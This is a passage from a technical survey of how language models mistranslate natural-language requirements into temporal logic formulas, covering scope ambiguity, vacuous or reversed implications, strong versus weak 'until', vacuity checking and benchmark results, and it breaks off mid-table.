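Two people can parse the same sentence differently and sometimes still arrive at the same meaning. Cosler and colleagues' example "a holds until b holds or always a holds" can become (a U b) ∨ G a or a U (b ∨ G a), which are equivalent. In the second formula, a holds until a position where either b holds or a holds from then on. If b holds there, a U b is true. If a holds from then on, G a is true, because a also held at every earlier position.

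The equivalence depends on a appearing twice. In "a holds until b holds or always d holds", the two trees have different meanings. Suppose that a is true at positions 0 and 1, d is true only from position 2 on, and b is never true. This trace satisfies a U (b ∨ G d) but not (a U b) ∨ G d.

The same benchmark contains a sentence where the grouping matters. It requires that, if b holds, "in the next step, c holds until a holds or always c holds". The expert's formula, b → X((c U a) ∨ G c), puts both alternatives inside the next step. "Always c holds" could also go outside it, giving b → (X(c U a) ∨ G c). If b is true only at position 0, c is true only from position 1 on, and a is never true, the expert's formula is true and the other is false. The second reading is a little strained but not unreasonable. Cosler and colleagues would still count it as an error because it differs from the expert's.

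An unexpected tree is a scope error only if the formula has a meaning that the sentence does not support. Otherwise, it is harmless or reflects a defensible reading.

Some researchers accept more than one formula for an ambiguous sentence. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic for what groups of agents can bring about. One of its examples, "Every agent can prevent a breach," can mean that each agent can prevent some breach, perhaps a different one for each agent, or that every agent can prevent the same breach. In the paper's dataset of 1,100 handwritten items, sentences of this type have two reference formulas whenever both readings are admissible.

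#### Asking ChatGPT for every reading

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find all the readings of an ambiguous sentence. Its main example is the robot instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." A, B and C are regions, and each letter in a formula means that the robot is in that region.

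| Scope of "while avoiding A" | Formula |
|---|---|
| only "reach C" | F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A) |
| the whole task | F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A |

A robot that drives through A and arrives at B in time satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

On 29 March 2026, Fushimi and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Thinking, five sentences of this kind. They entered each sentence in a new chat and asked for a numbered list of formulas without duplicates. The researchers had worked out 14 reference readings by hand. ChatGPT also returned 14 formulas, 11 of which matched a reference after canonicalization (rewriting formulas into a standard form).

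| Instruction, in short | Readings | Formulas returned | Formulas matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C while avoiding A, one deadline | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B or C while avoiding A, two deadlines | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, then C while avoiding A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B, then C, then D while avoiding A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, then C or D while avoiding A | 5 | 5 | 4 |

All three failures concern when the robot must avoid A. In the full sentence for the third row, the robot has 10 seconds to get to B and must "then reach C within 15 seconds while avoiding A". If "while avoiding A" applies only to the second step, the reference formula is F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15] C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A), which requires the robot to avoid A for 15 seconds after reaching B. ChatGPT wrote F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15](C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A)), which puts G inside the inner F, so the 15 seconds of avoiding A begin when the robot reaches C.

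Suppose the robot reaches B after 5 seconds, crosses A after 10, reaches C after 15 and stays there. ChatGPT's formula is true for this run, although the instruction was meant to prevent the robot from crossing A on its way to C.

ChatGPT's other formula for this sentence contains the same mistake. It also requires the robot to avoid A for the first ten seconds, but not between the tenth second and the arrival at C. The third failure, in the last row, has a tree that suits one of the readings, but its window is too short. It forbids A for 15 seconds, although the robot may take 10 seconds to reach B and another 15 to reach C.

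ChatGPT placed the same kind of condition correctly in the longer sentence with B, C and D, so it can evidently get this right but doesn't always. Fushimi and colleagues report only one set of answers from one prompt, and they warn that the results depend on the wording.

All the reference formulas require the robot to keep avoiding A until the window closes, even if it has already reached its goal. But many readers would take "reach C while avoiding A" to mean that the robot must avoid A only until it reaches C. That reading calls for the "until" operator, as in (¬A) U[0,15] C, but the prompt did not list "until" among the permitted operators.

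Fushimi and colleagues built a system that found all 14 readings. It uses a conventional grammar parser, keeps up to 40 parse trees for each sentence, turns them into formulas with fixed templates and merges the duplicates. The researchers designed the templates for sentences of this type, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the system would handle other requirements. The system also scores the readings, and it gives 99% to the narrow reading of "B, then C while avoiding A". This figure reflects how the parser ranks parse trees, not what people usually mean.

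### How common scope errors are

Danso and colleagues call misplaced temporal operators the dominant failure in their tests. They report that the models' formulas agreed with the reference formulas on 57.2% of the propositions and 36.7% of the operators, and matched their exact structure in only 18.7% of cases.

These numbers are consistent with the claim but do not prove it. Wrong operators lower the agreement on operators even when every scope is right. A different structure isn't always a mistake, since G a ∧ G b and G(a ∧ b) are equivalent. The paper's rate of equivalent formulas, 24.37%, is higher than its rate of structural matches. If a match means an identical tree and both figures cover the same outputs, almost a quarter of the correct formulas had a different structure from the reference. The outputs that appear to have been entered twice may also have lowered all three figures.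 The 57.2% agreement on propositions is surprisingly low for a test that supplied them.

The claim that this type of error dominates is based on the researchers' reading of incorrect outputs, and they give no count by type. Models often mistranslated the phrase "after the last state in which x1 holds". If x2 must hold forever after that state, a correct formula is G((x1 ∧ X G ¬x1) → X G x2), where x1 ∧ X G ¬x1 identifies the last occurrence of x1. The shorter G(x1 → X G x2) is too strong because it requires x2 to hold forever after the first occurrence.

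Models made similar errors with sentences about the past. They often nested Y and S incorrectly when translating "It previously held that if x1 was true then x2 was true before that". "Before that" refers to a time before the moment introduced by "previously", so its operator must go inside the operator for "previously".

Wang and colleagues give a breakdown by type. They divide their LTL and STL instructions into three tiers by the number of atomic propositions in the reference, and report GPT-5.2's error rate for each tier.

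| Propositions in the reference | LTL translations wrong | STL translations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| at most 2 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 43.4% |
| 4 or more | 50.3% | 55.1% |

In the simplest LTL tier, 41.9% of the errors were scope or nesting errors and 52.9% were operator confusions, such as F in place of G. Since 64.9% of the translations in this tier were wrong, roughly 27% of all translations in the tier had a scope or nesting error and 34% used the wrong operator. With more propositions, the errors became more varied, and mistakes with connectives such as "and" and "or" rose from 7.0% to 25.0%.

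In the only count that separates the two types, wrong operators were somewhat more common than wrong scopes. Quansah and colleagues found 69 misplaced or wrong operators among 100 incorrect formulas, but they put both types in one category, so their figure can't be used to compare them. Some errors are also hard to classify. The STL formula with the interval [3,12] on the outer G lacks an operator and has an interval in the wrong place, so it could count as either type. Wang and colleagues give no rule for such cases, and their only example of an LTL scope error is an unfilled template with a note that the until operator covered too little.

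The simplest LTL instructions were the hardest. Wang and colleagues explain that a six-word instruction "concentrates its entire difficulty in operator arrangement". The model only has to copy the propositions, which are placeholders such as prop_1, so almost all the possible errors are in the choice and order of operators. A short sentence also gives few clues about that order.

GPT-5.2 translated one of their instructions, "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)", as (F prop_1) → G ¬prop_2, which means that if prop_1 ever holds, prop_2 must never hold, even before prop_1 does. But the instruction is ambiguous, because it can be read just as naturally as G(prop_1 → G ¬prop_2), which forbids prop_2 only from the moment prop_1 holds. If prop_2 is true at position 0 and prop_1 at position 1, and neither holds again, the first formula is false and the second is true.

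The explanation accounts for the types of error better than for their number. Longer instructions also contain temporal operators, and they give the model more chances to make errors. The tiers are based on the number of propositions, not operators, so a formula in the simplest tier can still contain several nested operators. With STL, the same model made the most errors in the tier with the most propositions. Ambiguous wording probably also contributes to the high LTL figure, since each item has only one reference.

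## Implications that are vacuous, reversed or replaced by "and"

Many requirements have the form "if this happens, then that must hold", which seems to translate directly into the arrow →. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a formula can resemble the requirement and still leave the most important case unconstrained. Models also reverse the condition and the consequence, or write "and" instead of "if-then".

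### Vacuity in model checking

The formula G(request → F grant) is vacuously true on any trace without requests. A model checker will therefore report success for a system that never receives requests, even if the system cannot grant anything. Beer and colleagues developed an efficient test for such vacuous successes in the late 1990s. Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that the test worked for a restricted set of properties and that Kupferman and Vardi then extended the idea to more expressive languages.

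Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025), in *LASA*, a paper on security properties for chips, quote Kupferman and Vardi's definition. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some subformula (a part that is itself a formula) does not affect the result. To test a subformula, a tool replaces it with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, the subformula makes no difference. For F grant in the request formula, the two replacements are:

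- G(request → true), which holds in every system.
- G(request → false), which is equivalent to G ¬request.

In a system without requests, both versions hold, so F grant makes no difference and the original formula holds vacuously. If a request can arrive, the version with "false" fails, so F grant matters.

This test can give the wrong result if the subformula occurs more than once. G(p ↔ X p) means that p never changes. Replacing both occurrences of p with "true", or both with "false", gives a formula that always holds, although the original formula depends on p. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues) therefore uses a definition that replaces the subformula with a new proposition x, which may be true or false at any position, so G(x ↔ X x) fails as soon as x changes.

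Vacuity depends on both the formula and the system. G(request → F grant) correctly translates its requirement, but it holds vacuously if no request ever occurs, which may point to a fault in the system or in the engineer's description of it.

Other formulas are true on every trace. Suppose the requirement is that every request must be repeated later, and a model writes G(request → F request). Because F includes the present, each request satisfies F request by itself. The correct translation is G(request → X F request).

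An implication can also be too weak, accepting traces that the requirement forbids, even if the system often makes its condition true and some traces violate the formula.

### "Allowed except during EMCON and HERO"

One of the requirements in Newcomb and Ochoa's test allows manual override except during EMCON and HERO. These are military conditions that restrict transmissions: EMCON stands for emission control, and HERO for hazards of electromagnetic radiation to ordnance. Only about one in six of the models' formulas for this requirement were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote:

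G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Here a means that an automatic control mode is active, e that EMCON is active, h that HERO is active, and p that the system permits manual override.

Suppose that automatic mode and EMCON are active at every position of a trace, and that the system always permits manual override. This trace violates the requirement at every position. It still satisfies the formula, because e is always true, which makes a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h false and the implication true. The formula constrains only what happens outside EMCON and HERO, so it leaves out the exception, which was the point of the requirement.

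Newcomb and Ochoa explain this weakness, but the formula is also too strong. If neither condition is active now and EMCON begins at the next position, X p is true only if permission holds at that position, where under the requirement it should no longer hold. A model checker would report a counterexample for a system that correctly refuses the override as soon as EMCON begins.

The table compares some possible repairs on three traces. The automatic mode is active throughout, and HERO never is.

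| Formula | EMCON and permission at every position | No EMCON and no permission at any position | Permission only at position 0, EMCON from position 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the requirement should give | false | false | true |
| G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), the model's formula | true | false | false |
| G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → p), without X | true | false | true |
| G(p → (a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h)), with the arrow reversed | false | true | true |
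| G((a ∧ (e ∨ h)) → ¬p), only the ban | false | true | true |
| G(a → (p ↔ (¬e ∧ ¬h))), permission and ban | false | false | true |

Removing X fixes the timing but does not add the missing ban. Newcomb and Ochoa describe the error as an implication in the wrong direction, but reversing the arrow does not fully correct it. The reversed formula never requires the system to permit anything, and it forbids permission whenever the automatic mode is off, which is not in the requirement.

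The last formula combines the ban with the version without X and gives the right result on all three traces. It uses e ∨ h for the exception, although the English has "and", because either condition alone withdraws permission. A model that copied the "and" would ban the override only when EMCON and HERO were both active.

Across their whole test, Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 23 errors in which a formula could be true even when the requirement was violated, and 7 in which the formula contained an implication that the requirement did not.

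### Can LTL express permission?

The word "allowed" causes a further problem. GPT-5 mini's proposition p means that the system permits the override. This can be a fact about a state, such as whether a button is enabled, which LTL can express. If a model instead used a proposition o, meaning that an operator actually overrides the system, G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → o) would require the operator to override it whenever a is true and e and h are false.

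With o, LTL can express the ban, as G((a ∧ (e ∨ h)) → ¬o), but not the permission. A system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its possible runs do. If some of a system's runs contain overrides and those runs are removed, the remaining runs still satisfy every LTL formula that the original system satisfied, so no LTL formula can require an override to be possible.

The branching-time logic CTL can express this as AG((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → EX o), which means that every reachable state where the exception does not apply has at least one possible next state in which the operator overrides the system.

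GPT-5 mini's formula is too strong even on a very lenient reading of the requirement, because X p can require permission after EMCON has begun. On that reading, the requirement grants permission outside EMCON and HERO and leaves everything else open, so a one-way implication would be enough. An engineer would hardly read "except" that way, though, because these conditions exist to prevent dangerous or revealing transmissions.

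The same issue arises with a requirement that only the person who started a phone call should be able to talk, and everyone else should only be able to listen. The models' formulas were correct 27% of the time. Newcomb and Ochoa report that many formulas covered only the talking user or only the listening users, which they classify as missing logic.

Whether the formula is missing anything depends on what its propositions mean. If talk_u means that user u talks and init_u means that u started the call, then G(talk_u → init_u), repeated for each user, already prevents everyone else from talking. LTL cannot express the rest of the requirement, that the initiator can talk and the others can listen, using propositions that describe actions. If the propositions describe permissions, such as may_talk_u and may_listen_u, a formula that leaves out the listeners is incomplete.

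### Exceptions to a duty

A formula of the same shape as GPT-5 mini's can be right when the exception applies to a duty instead of a permission. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an aerospace example. When the navigation system uses two inertial modules, the attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored".

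Let d mean that the system uses both modules, w that the angle is the weighted average, s that the system has switched to a single module, and g that the GPS signal is back.

- GPT-4o wrote G((d ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬g) → w).
- The reference is G(d → (w U (s ∨ g))).

Ma and colleagues call GPT-4o's formula wrong because it puts the exceptions into the condition and leaves out "until". But the reference entails GPT-4o's formula. If d holds and neither exception does, the until-formula can only be true if w holds now. GPT-4o's formula is therefore weaker, and it accepts only two kinds of trace that the reference rejects:

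- The system uses both modules, the angle stays the weighted average forever, and neither exception ever occurs. The reference rejects this because U requires an exception to happen eventually.
- The system stops using both modules without either exception, and the angle is then no longer the weighted average. The reference still demands the average because d held earlier.

The English allows the first trace, because "unless" does not require the GPS signal to come back. It seems to allow the second too, because the rule applies only while the system uses both modules. GPT-4o's formula is probably the better translation.

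"Must, unless" and "allowed, except" sound similar in English but need different formulas. "Must, unless" creates a duty and lifts it in certain cases, so putting the exceptions into the condition is enough. "Allowed, except" normally forbids something in the exceptional cases, so the formula needs a separate ban.

Ma and colleagues judged 49 of GPT-4o's 112 translations of aerospace requirements correct. That number may be too low if they treated other exceptions in the same way. They found a more convincing error in another requirement, where the system "will" eventually choose one of four navigation calculations. GPT-4o left out F and so required the choice immediately.

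### "Only if"

"If" and "only if" express implications in opposite directions. "Lights are only on if somebody is in the room" means G(l → r), where l means the lights are on and r means somebody is in the room. Reading "only if" as "if" gives G(r → l), which allows the lights to be on in an empty room.

In their smart-home prompt, Cosler and colleagues translate "only if" in a third way, as an equivalence (↔). Their prompt also leaves out brackets, but the table includes them when comparing the three formulas on traces where nothing ever changes.

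| Somebody in the room | Lights on | G(l → r) | G(r → l) | G(l ↔ r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | true |
| yes | no | true | false | false |
| no | yes | false | true | false |
| no | no | true | true | true |

The equivalence correctly keeps the lights off in an empty room, but it also requires them to be on whenever anyone is there, even if that person is asleep. In everyday English, people sometimes use "only if" to mean "exactly if". A parent who tells a child "you get dessert only if you finish your vegetables" usually implies that finishing them will be enough. A requirement for a lighting system doesn't imply that someone's presence is enough to turn the lights on.

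Cosler and colleagues offer this prompt as an illustration and did not use it for their main results. Another prompt, which they did test, gets the direction right by translating "a can only happen if b happened before" as ¬a U b, which forbids a until b happens. The formula is still too strong because it requires b to happen eventually, while the sentence allows runs in which neither a nor b happens.

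### "And" in place of "if-then"

When Cosler and colleagues gave their tool the sentence "whenever a holds, b holds as well", it produced G(a ∧ b) instead of the correct G(a → b). The tool's formula requires a and b to be true at every position, so it rejects any trace in which a is ever false. The requirement allows many of these traces, including those where a never holds.

The tool translates a sentence piece by piece, so the phrase "as well" may have led it to use "and". The user could fix the formula by changing the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b". "Whenever" would then supply G, and the arrow would connect the two propositions.

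Like other formulas that are too strong, G(a ∧ b) is usually easy to notice. If a means that somebody has pressed a button and b means that a lamp is on, a model checker will print a counterexample in which nobody has pressed the button. A synthesis tool would report that no system satisfies the formula, because the system cannot make someone press the button at every moment.

Inside F, the mistake is to use implication where conjunction is needed. "At some point, a request arrives and the system grants it immediately" should become F(request ∧ grant). The formula F(request → grant) is too weak, because a single moment without a request makes it true.

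### What a vacuity check would find

Suppose an engineer notices the timing problem in the manual-override formula and removes the X operator. The resulting formula, G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → p), still lacks the ban. A model checker reports that the system satisfies it, and the engineer runs a vacuity check.

The simplest check is whether the condition can ever be true. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which language models write assertions (formal properties of a chip design) and the commercial tool JasperGold runs this check on each one. For the override formula, the tool would look for a run that reaches a state where a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h is true. Replacing p with "false" gives the same answer, because the formula then becomes G ¬(a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h).

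A more thorough check also tests each part of the condition. To test whether e matters, the tool removes ¬e, which leaves the stronger formula G((a ∧ ¬h) → p). If the system satisfies this formula too, EMCON makes no difference. The tool tests a and h in the same way.

The table shows the result for four systems, all of which satisfy the engineer's formula. Except where noted in the table, a, e and h can occur in any combination.

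| System | Can the condition be true? | Parts that make no difference | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| never enters the automatic mode | no | e, h and p, at least | trivially met |
| always permits the override | yes | a, e and h | broken |
| permits the override when the condition is true, and otherwise at random | yes | none | broken |
| permits the override exactly when the condition is true | yes | none | met |

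The simple check gives a warning only for the system that never enters the automatic mode. The thorough check also gives a warning for the system that always permits the override, because EMCON and HERO have no effect in that system. This second warning could help the engineer find the fault, even though the formula does not forbid it.

Neither check distinguishes the last two systems. The one that acts at random permits some overrides during EMCON and refuses others. Those refusals make the formula false when ¬e is removed, so e seems to matter. A vacuity check can therefore catch a weak implication only if the system happens to make part of the formula irrelevant.

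Formulas that are true on every trace can escape these checks too. In G(request → F request), the condition is true whenever a request arrives, so the simple check gives no warning. Replacing one side of the implication at a time gives G F request or G ¬request. If some run contains one request and then no more, it violates both, so both sides seem to matter and this check gives no warning either.

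A better method is to test the formula on a system with no restrictions, as in an equivalence check. If the formula holds there, it is true on every trace. Fisman and colleagues list this among the obvious quality checks for a formula, along with testing whether any trace satisfies it.

They also propose a broader test, which needs no system either. A formula is *inherently vacuous* if replacing some subformula with an arbitrary proposition gives an equivalent formula. In their example, G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant) is equivalent to G F grant, so busy is irrelevant. The test would also flag the VLTL-Bench reference prop_1 U (G F prop_2), because prop_1 makes no difference. It would not flag the override formula, which lacks the ban but has no redundant part. A tool can detect the missing ban only by comparing the formula with the requirement.

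*CoT-TL* (2024) checks LTL written by a language model without needing a system to check it against. It uses Spot to test whether the formula can be turned into an automaton, a kind of state machine, and sends any error message back to the model. The paper summarises the test as accepting a formula if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable. Taken literally, this would accept only formulas that are true on every trace and therefore rule nothing out. The rest of the description suggests that the tool instead checks for formulas that are malformed or that no trace can satisfy.

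### Vacuity in model-written properties

Translation benchmarks usually pair a sentence with a formula but include no system to check the formula against, so they can't measure how often language models' formulas hold vacuously. The available figures come mostly from chip design. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) examined assertions that two language-model tools, SANGAM and AssertionForge, had generated for two designs.

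| Design | Tool | Assertions | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 (29%) |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 (23%) |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 (22%) |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 (33%) |

In total, 244 of the 905 assertions (27%) were vacuous. The share among the assertions that passed may be higher, because the totals seem to include every assertion the tools generated. For the last row, the paper gives 35.88%, which does not match its counts.

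Mali and Karfa attribute the problem to names that do not exist in the design. If an assertion's condition refers to such a name, the condition may never become true. One of their examples has the form ¬tmp ∨ (...), which is equivalent to tmp → (...). The part in brackets gives a bit of a sum the opposite of its correct value. But tmp appears only in the written specification, so if the tool treats it as always false, the assertion passes anyway.

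These figures are better evidence of mismatched names than of misunderstood implications, because a model could get the logic of every assertion right and still produce vacuous ones.

Ankireddy and colleagues report a much lower rate. Their filter removed 20 of 377 properties that they had judged correct, or about 5%. However, the filter was a language model prompted with nine theorems about vacuity, several of which concern how much time or memory a check needs and don't help decide whether a particular formula is vacuous. The prompt is also confusing because it requires a non-vacuous property to *fail* at least one of the theorems' conditions, while the paper treats a violation as a sign of vacuity.

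Such a check needs the design, as their own example shows. One property applies only when a counter is greater than 1, which never happens if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether the counter gets stuck, so the 5% figure is a poor estimate of how many properties were vacuous.

Successful checks can also be vacuous when a language model writes the description of the system itself. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to write system descriptions in the specification language TLA+. Of 300 outputs, 30 passed the model checker. Nine of these described systems that never left their initial state, and another nine were checked only for whether their variables had values of the right type, which left 12 meaningful passes.

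Bisharat and colleagues also applied a stricter test. They replaced the checked property with "true" and counted the original pass as meaningful only if the new run failed. Five of the 18 outputs they could test this way met the standard. But removing a check from a successful run should not create a violation. These five runs may have failed because some descriptions also used the property elsewhere, for example to define their initial states, so the count of 12 is more informative.

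A property can pass verification non-vacuously and still not match its requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 deliberately mismatched pairs, each a description and a contract in the programming language Dafny, and every contract passes verification.

Changing the system instead of the formula can expose weak properties that are not vacuous. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) insert small faults into a chip design and test whether the model-written assertions detect them. For the override formula without X, a suitable fault would make a correct system permit the override during EMCON. The formula would still hold, showing the engineer that it does not test the exception.

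## Wrong, missing and invented temporal operators

A formula can have the right structure and still contain the wrong temporal operator. In the simplest group of LTL instructions that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, more than half of the errors were of this kind. Most documented cases arise either because the English leaves the timing unstated, as in "the output will be set", or because a word such as "until" or "rises" suggests an operator that the sentence does not call for.

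### "Always" and "eventually"

Danso and colleagues report that models occasionally wrote F where the requirement called for G, or the reverse, but give no example or count. A requirement such as "the tank must be empty at some point" should be translated as F empty. A trace in which the tank is empty only at position 3 satisfies F empty but violates G empty, which requires the tank to be empty throughout.

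G φ entails F φ, so writing G in place of F usually makes a formula too strong, and writing F in place of G makes it too weak. The effect is reversed inside the condition of an implication. Given "If the valve sticks at any time, the system must eventually file a report", a model that took "at any time" as a cue for G might write (G stuck) → (F report), which is too weak because it requires a report only if the valve is stuck at every moment.

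Models also make errors with combinations of G and F. The prompt used by Cosler and colleagues explains that G F means "infinitely often" but does not explain F G ("from some point on, always"), and they attribute some of their tool's failures to this omission.

Aruta and colleagues saw models write U where F was correct. F p requires only that p eventually happen, while q U p also requires q to hold until p happens. They report that this error became rare after fine-tuning. Their training data included copies of each requirement with the time expressions replaced by synonyms, which may have helped.

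### Missing operators

In their test of six models from 2025, Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 18 cases in which an expected temporal operator was missing and 6 in which a model misused an operator, counting connectives such as "and" as operators. The models' success rates imply that about 114 of the 450 formulas were incorrect. The models did fairly badly on a requirement that needed an implication with X or F, translating it correctly 63% of the time.

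The true number of missing operators may be higher. In one example from the paper, GPT-5.2 translated the easiest requirement as (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. This formula has no G, so it constrains only the first two positions. Suppose only a is true at position 0 and nothing is true afterwards. The formula holds because f ∨ ¬a is false at position 0, even though f ∨ ¬a is true from position 1 on and e never follows. With G in front, the formula would be false.

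Newcomb and Ochoa marked all 30 formulas for this requirement as correct. Either they left out the G when they printed this formula, or they accepted a formula without it. In ordinary requirements, a rule such as "if the connection fails, the system retries" applies at all times even without the word "always", and a human grader can easily read a formula without the G the same way.

### "Immediately" for "eventually"

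Ma and colleagues studied unstated timing in industrial requirements. They collected 112 requirements for spacecraft systems. Two annotators translated each one independently, and a senior engineer then reviewed the result. Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL has no clock.

GPT-4o was then given a short prompt with no examples, and it translated 49 requirements correctly (43.8%). About 100 of its outputs were well-formed, so roughly half of the formulas that a tool would accept had the wrong meaning. The model found 98.5% of the expected propositions, which suggests that its errors were mainly in the temporal relations between them.

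One of the two failures that the paper examines is the requirement about four navigation calculations. In a certain mode, the output "will be set to" one of the four. With v for the mode and o for "the output is one of the four", the formulas are equivalent to these:

- GPT-4o wrote G(v → o).
- The reference is G(v → F o).

Suppose the mode is active from position 0 on and the system sets the output at position 2. GPT-4o's formula is false at position 0, while the reference formula is true. Ma and colleagues explain that the system may need time to determine which calculation applies.

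An engineer familiar with the system would know this, but it isn't in the sentence. "Will be" can describe a later event or a standing rule, as in "visitors will be accompanied at all times". The reference is also very lenient, since it accepts a system that leaves the mode after one step and sets the output a thousand steps later. If the system has to choose while the mode is still active, the formula should be G(v → (v U (v ∧ o))).

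### Strong and weak "until"

The standard operator U is often called strong until because φ U ψ requires ψ to happen. The English word "until" does not require this. "Keep the door locked until the inspector arrives" still makes sense if the inspector never comes, so the right translation is locked W arrives, where W is weak until. On a trace where the door stays locked forever and the inspector never arrives, locked W arrives is true and locked U arrives is false.

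In synthesis, the strong version can make the task impossible, because no door controller can make an inspector arrive.

Some benchmarks use strong until (U) by default. Ma and colleagues give a typical item, "Once the light is red, it must remain red until it turns yellow", with the reference G(red → (red U yellow)). This formula rejects a light that stays red forever. The sentence restricts only what may follow red, although anyone who knows traffic lights expects yellow to come eventually. A model that used weak until (W) would fail an equivalence check against the reference.

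The prompts also push models towards strong until. The prompts used by Cosler and colleagues and by Danso and colleagues list U among the permitted operators but not W, so a model has to express a W b with other operators, as (a U b) ∨ G a. This is the expert's formula for "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which explicitly covers the case in which b never holds. Most sentences leave that case out. Replacing U with W would also correct Cosler and colleagues' own formula, ¬a U b, for "a can only happen if b happened before".

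Newcomb and Ochoa report better results. Their models got a simple "until" requirement right 97% of the time. They got a harder one, in which a system repeats a failed connection attempt until one of several stopping conditions occurs, right every time. But Newcomb and Ochoa explain a U b as meaning that a is true at least until b becomes true, which leaves open whether b must ever occur. If the graders worked from this explanation, they may not have distinguished between strong and weak until, so the scores may show only that the models used an until-operator where one belonged.

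### "Unless" as plain negation

"Unless" can also require weak until (W). The requirement "After a fault, the alarm must keep sounding unless an operator resets it" should be translated as G(fault → (alarm W reset)). If a model translates "unless" as "if not", it writes G((fault ∧ ¬reset) → alarm).

| Position | True propositions | alarm W reset | (fault ∧ ¬reset) → alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fault, alarm | false | true |
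| 1 and later | none | false | true |

The alarm stops after one step although nobody has reset it. The formula with W is false because a fault occurs at position 0 and alarm W reset does not hold there. The formula with plain negation is true because it requires the alarm only at the moment of the fault.

GPT-4o's translation of the aerospace requirement with "unless", the other failure that Ma and colleagues examine, also uses plain negation. The negation does little harm here because the trigger, the use of both navigation modules, is a lasting state rather than a momentary event like a fault. If the reference formula used W instead of U, it would agree with GPT-4o's formula on every trace where the system uses both modules throughout.

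Translating "unless" as plain negation is therefore a serious mistake when a brief event triggers a lasting duty, but mostly harmless when the trigger lasts as long as the duty. Both cases use the same word, so a translator has to know whether the trigger is an event or a state.

### Building the formula in stages

Ma and colleagues' remedy is Req2LTL, a system in which the language model builds a tree in an intermediate language, OnionL, and a program turns the tree into an LTL formula.

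The model first looks for the outermost scope of the requirement, which can be a time expression such as "always" or an operating mode such as "in navigation valid mode". A mode becomes the condition of an implication inside G. If the sentence names no scope, the model uses G by default. The model then breaks down the rest of the sentence. It looks for an operator with one argument, such as F or X, then for a connective such as "or", and repeats both steps on each part until only atomic statements remain. The program checks the resulting tree, for example that every "or" has two branches, and converts it by fixed rules.

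The table shows the percentage of the 112 requirements that each method translated correctly, as judged by two experts.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt without examples | 43.8 | 34.8 |
| Prompting method of nl2spec | 56.3 | 54.5 |
| Prompting method adapted from NL2TL | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| Req2LTL | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| Req2LTL without the tree | 65.2 | not reported |
| Req2LTL with the tree built in a single step | 58.9 | not reported |
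| Req2LTL without the check of the tree | 84.8 | not reported |

GPT-4o did worse when it built the whole tree at once than when it wrote LTL directly, so the tree alone does not explain the improvement. Working in stages seems to matter at least as much. One reason may be that the procedure makes the model check whether a temporal operator applies to each clause. When a sentence leaves its timing implicit, nothing else prompts the model to do this.

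Part of the gain may also come from conventions that Req2LTL shares with the reference formulas. Its prompt includes examples of typical industrial patterns and rules such as "use G by default", while the short prompt has neither. OnionL's two kinds of "until" both seem to require the later event to happen, as does the reference formula for the "unless" requirement. A system that shares the reference formulas' assumptions will match them more often, whether or not those assumptions fit the English. Nobody outside the team can check how much this contributes to the gain, because the requirements are confidential.

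The conversion rules also cannot correct a tree with the wrong meaning. One of the paper's examples requires that a temperature above 50 in valid mode eventually turn on a warning light. The paper describes the tree as having an implication under "eventually", which taken literally gives G(valid → F(hot → light)). This formula can hold even if the light never comes on, because a single later moment at 50 degrees or below makes hot → light true. The correct formula is G((valid ∧ hot) → F light).

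Req2LTL got 13 requirements wrong, and Ma and colleagues attribute all 13 errors to ambiguous or incomplete wording. In one case, a control system must start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The model chose F, which allows any finite delay. The researchers wanted X, which requires the adjustment at the very next step.

X is also questionable, because it rejects a system that needs two steps to get ready and then starts without delay. "As soon as possible" depends on when the system is able to start, so the formula needs a proposition for that, here called ready. G(command → (¬ready W start)) then requires the system to start no later than the first moment it is ready. Engineers corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes by editing diagrams of the trees, but for a phrase like this one they had to decide what the requirement meant.

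### Counting steps

Small words also cause errors in counting steps. In Cosler and colleagues' example "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant a window, but the tool's formula specified an exact distance. The table compares four possible readings on traces where a is true only at position 0.

| Formula | b only at 0 | b only at 1 | b only at 2 | b at 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
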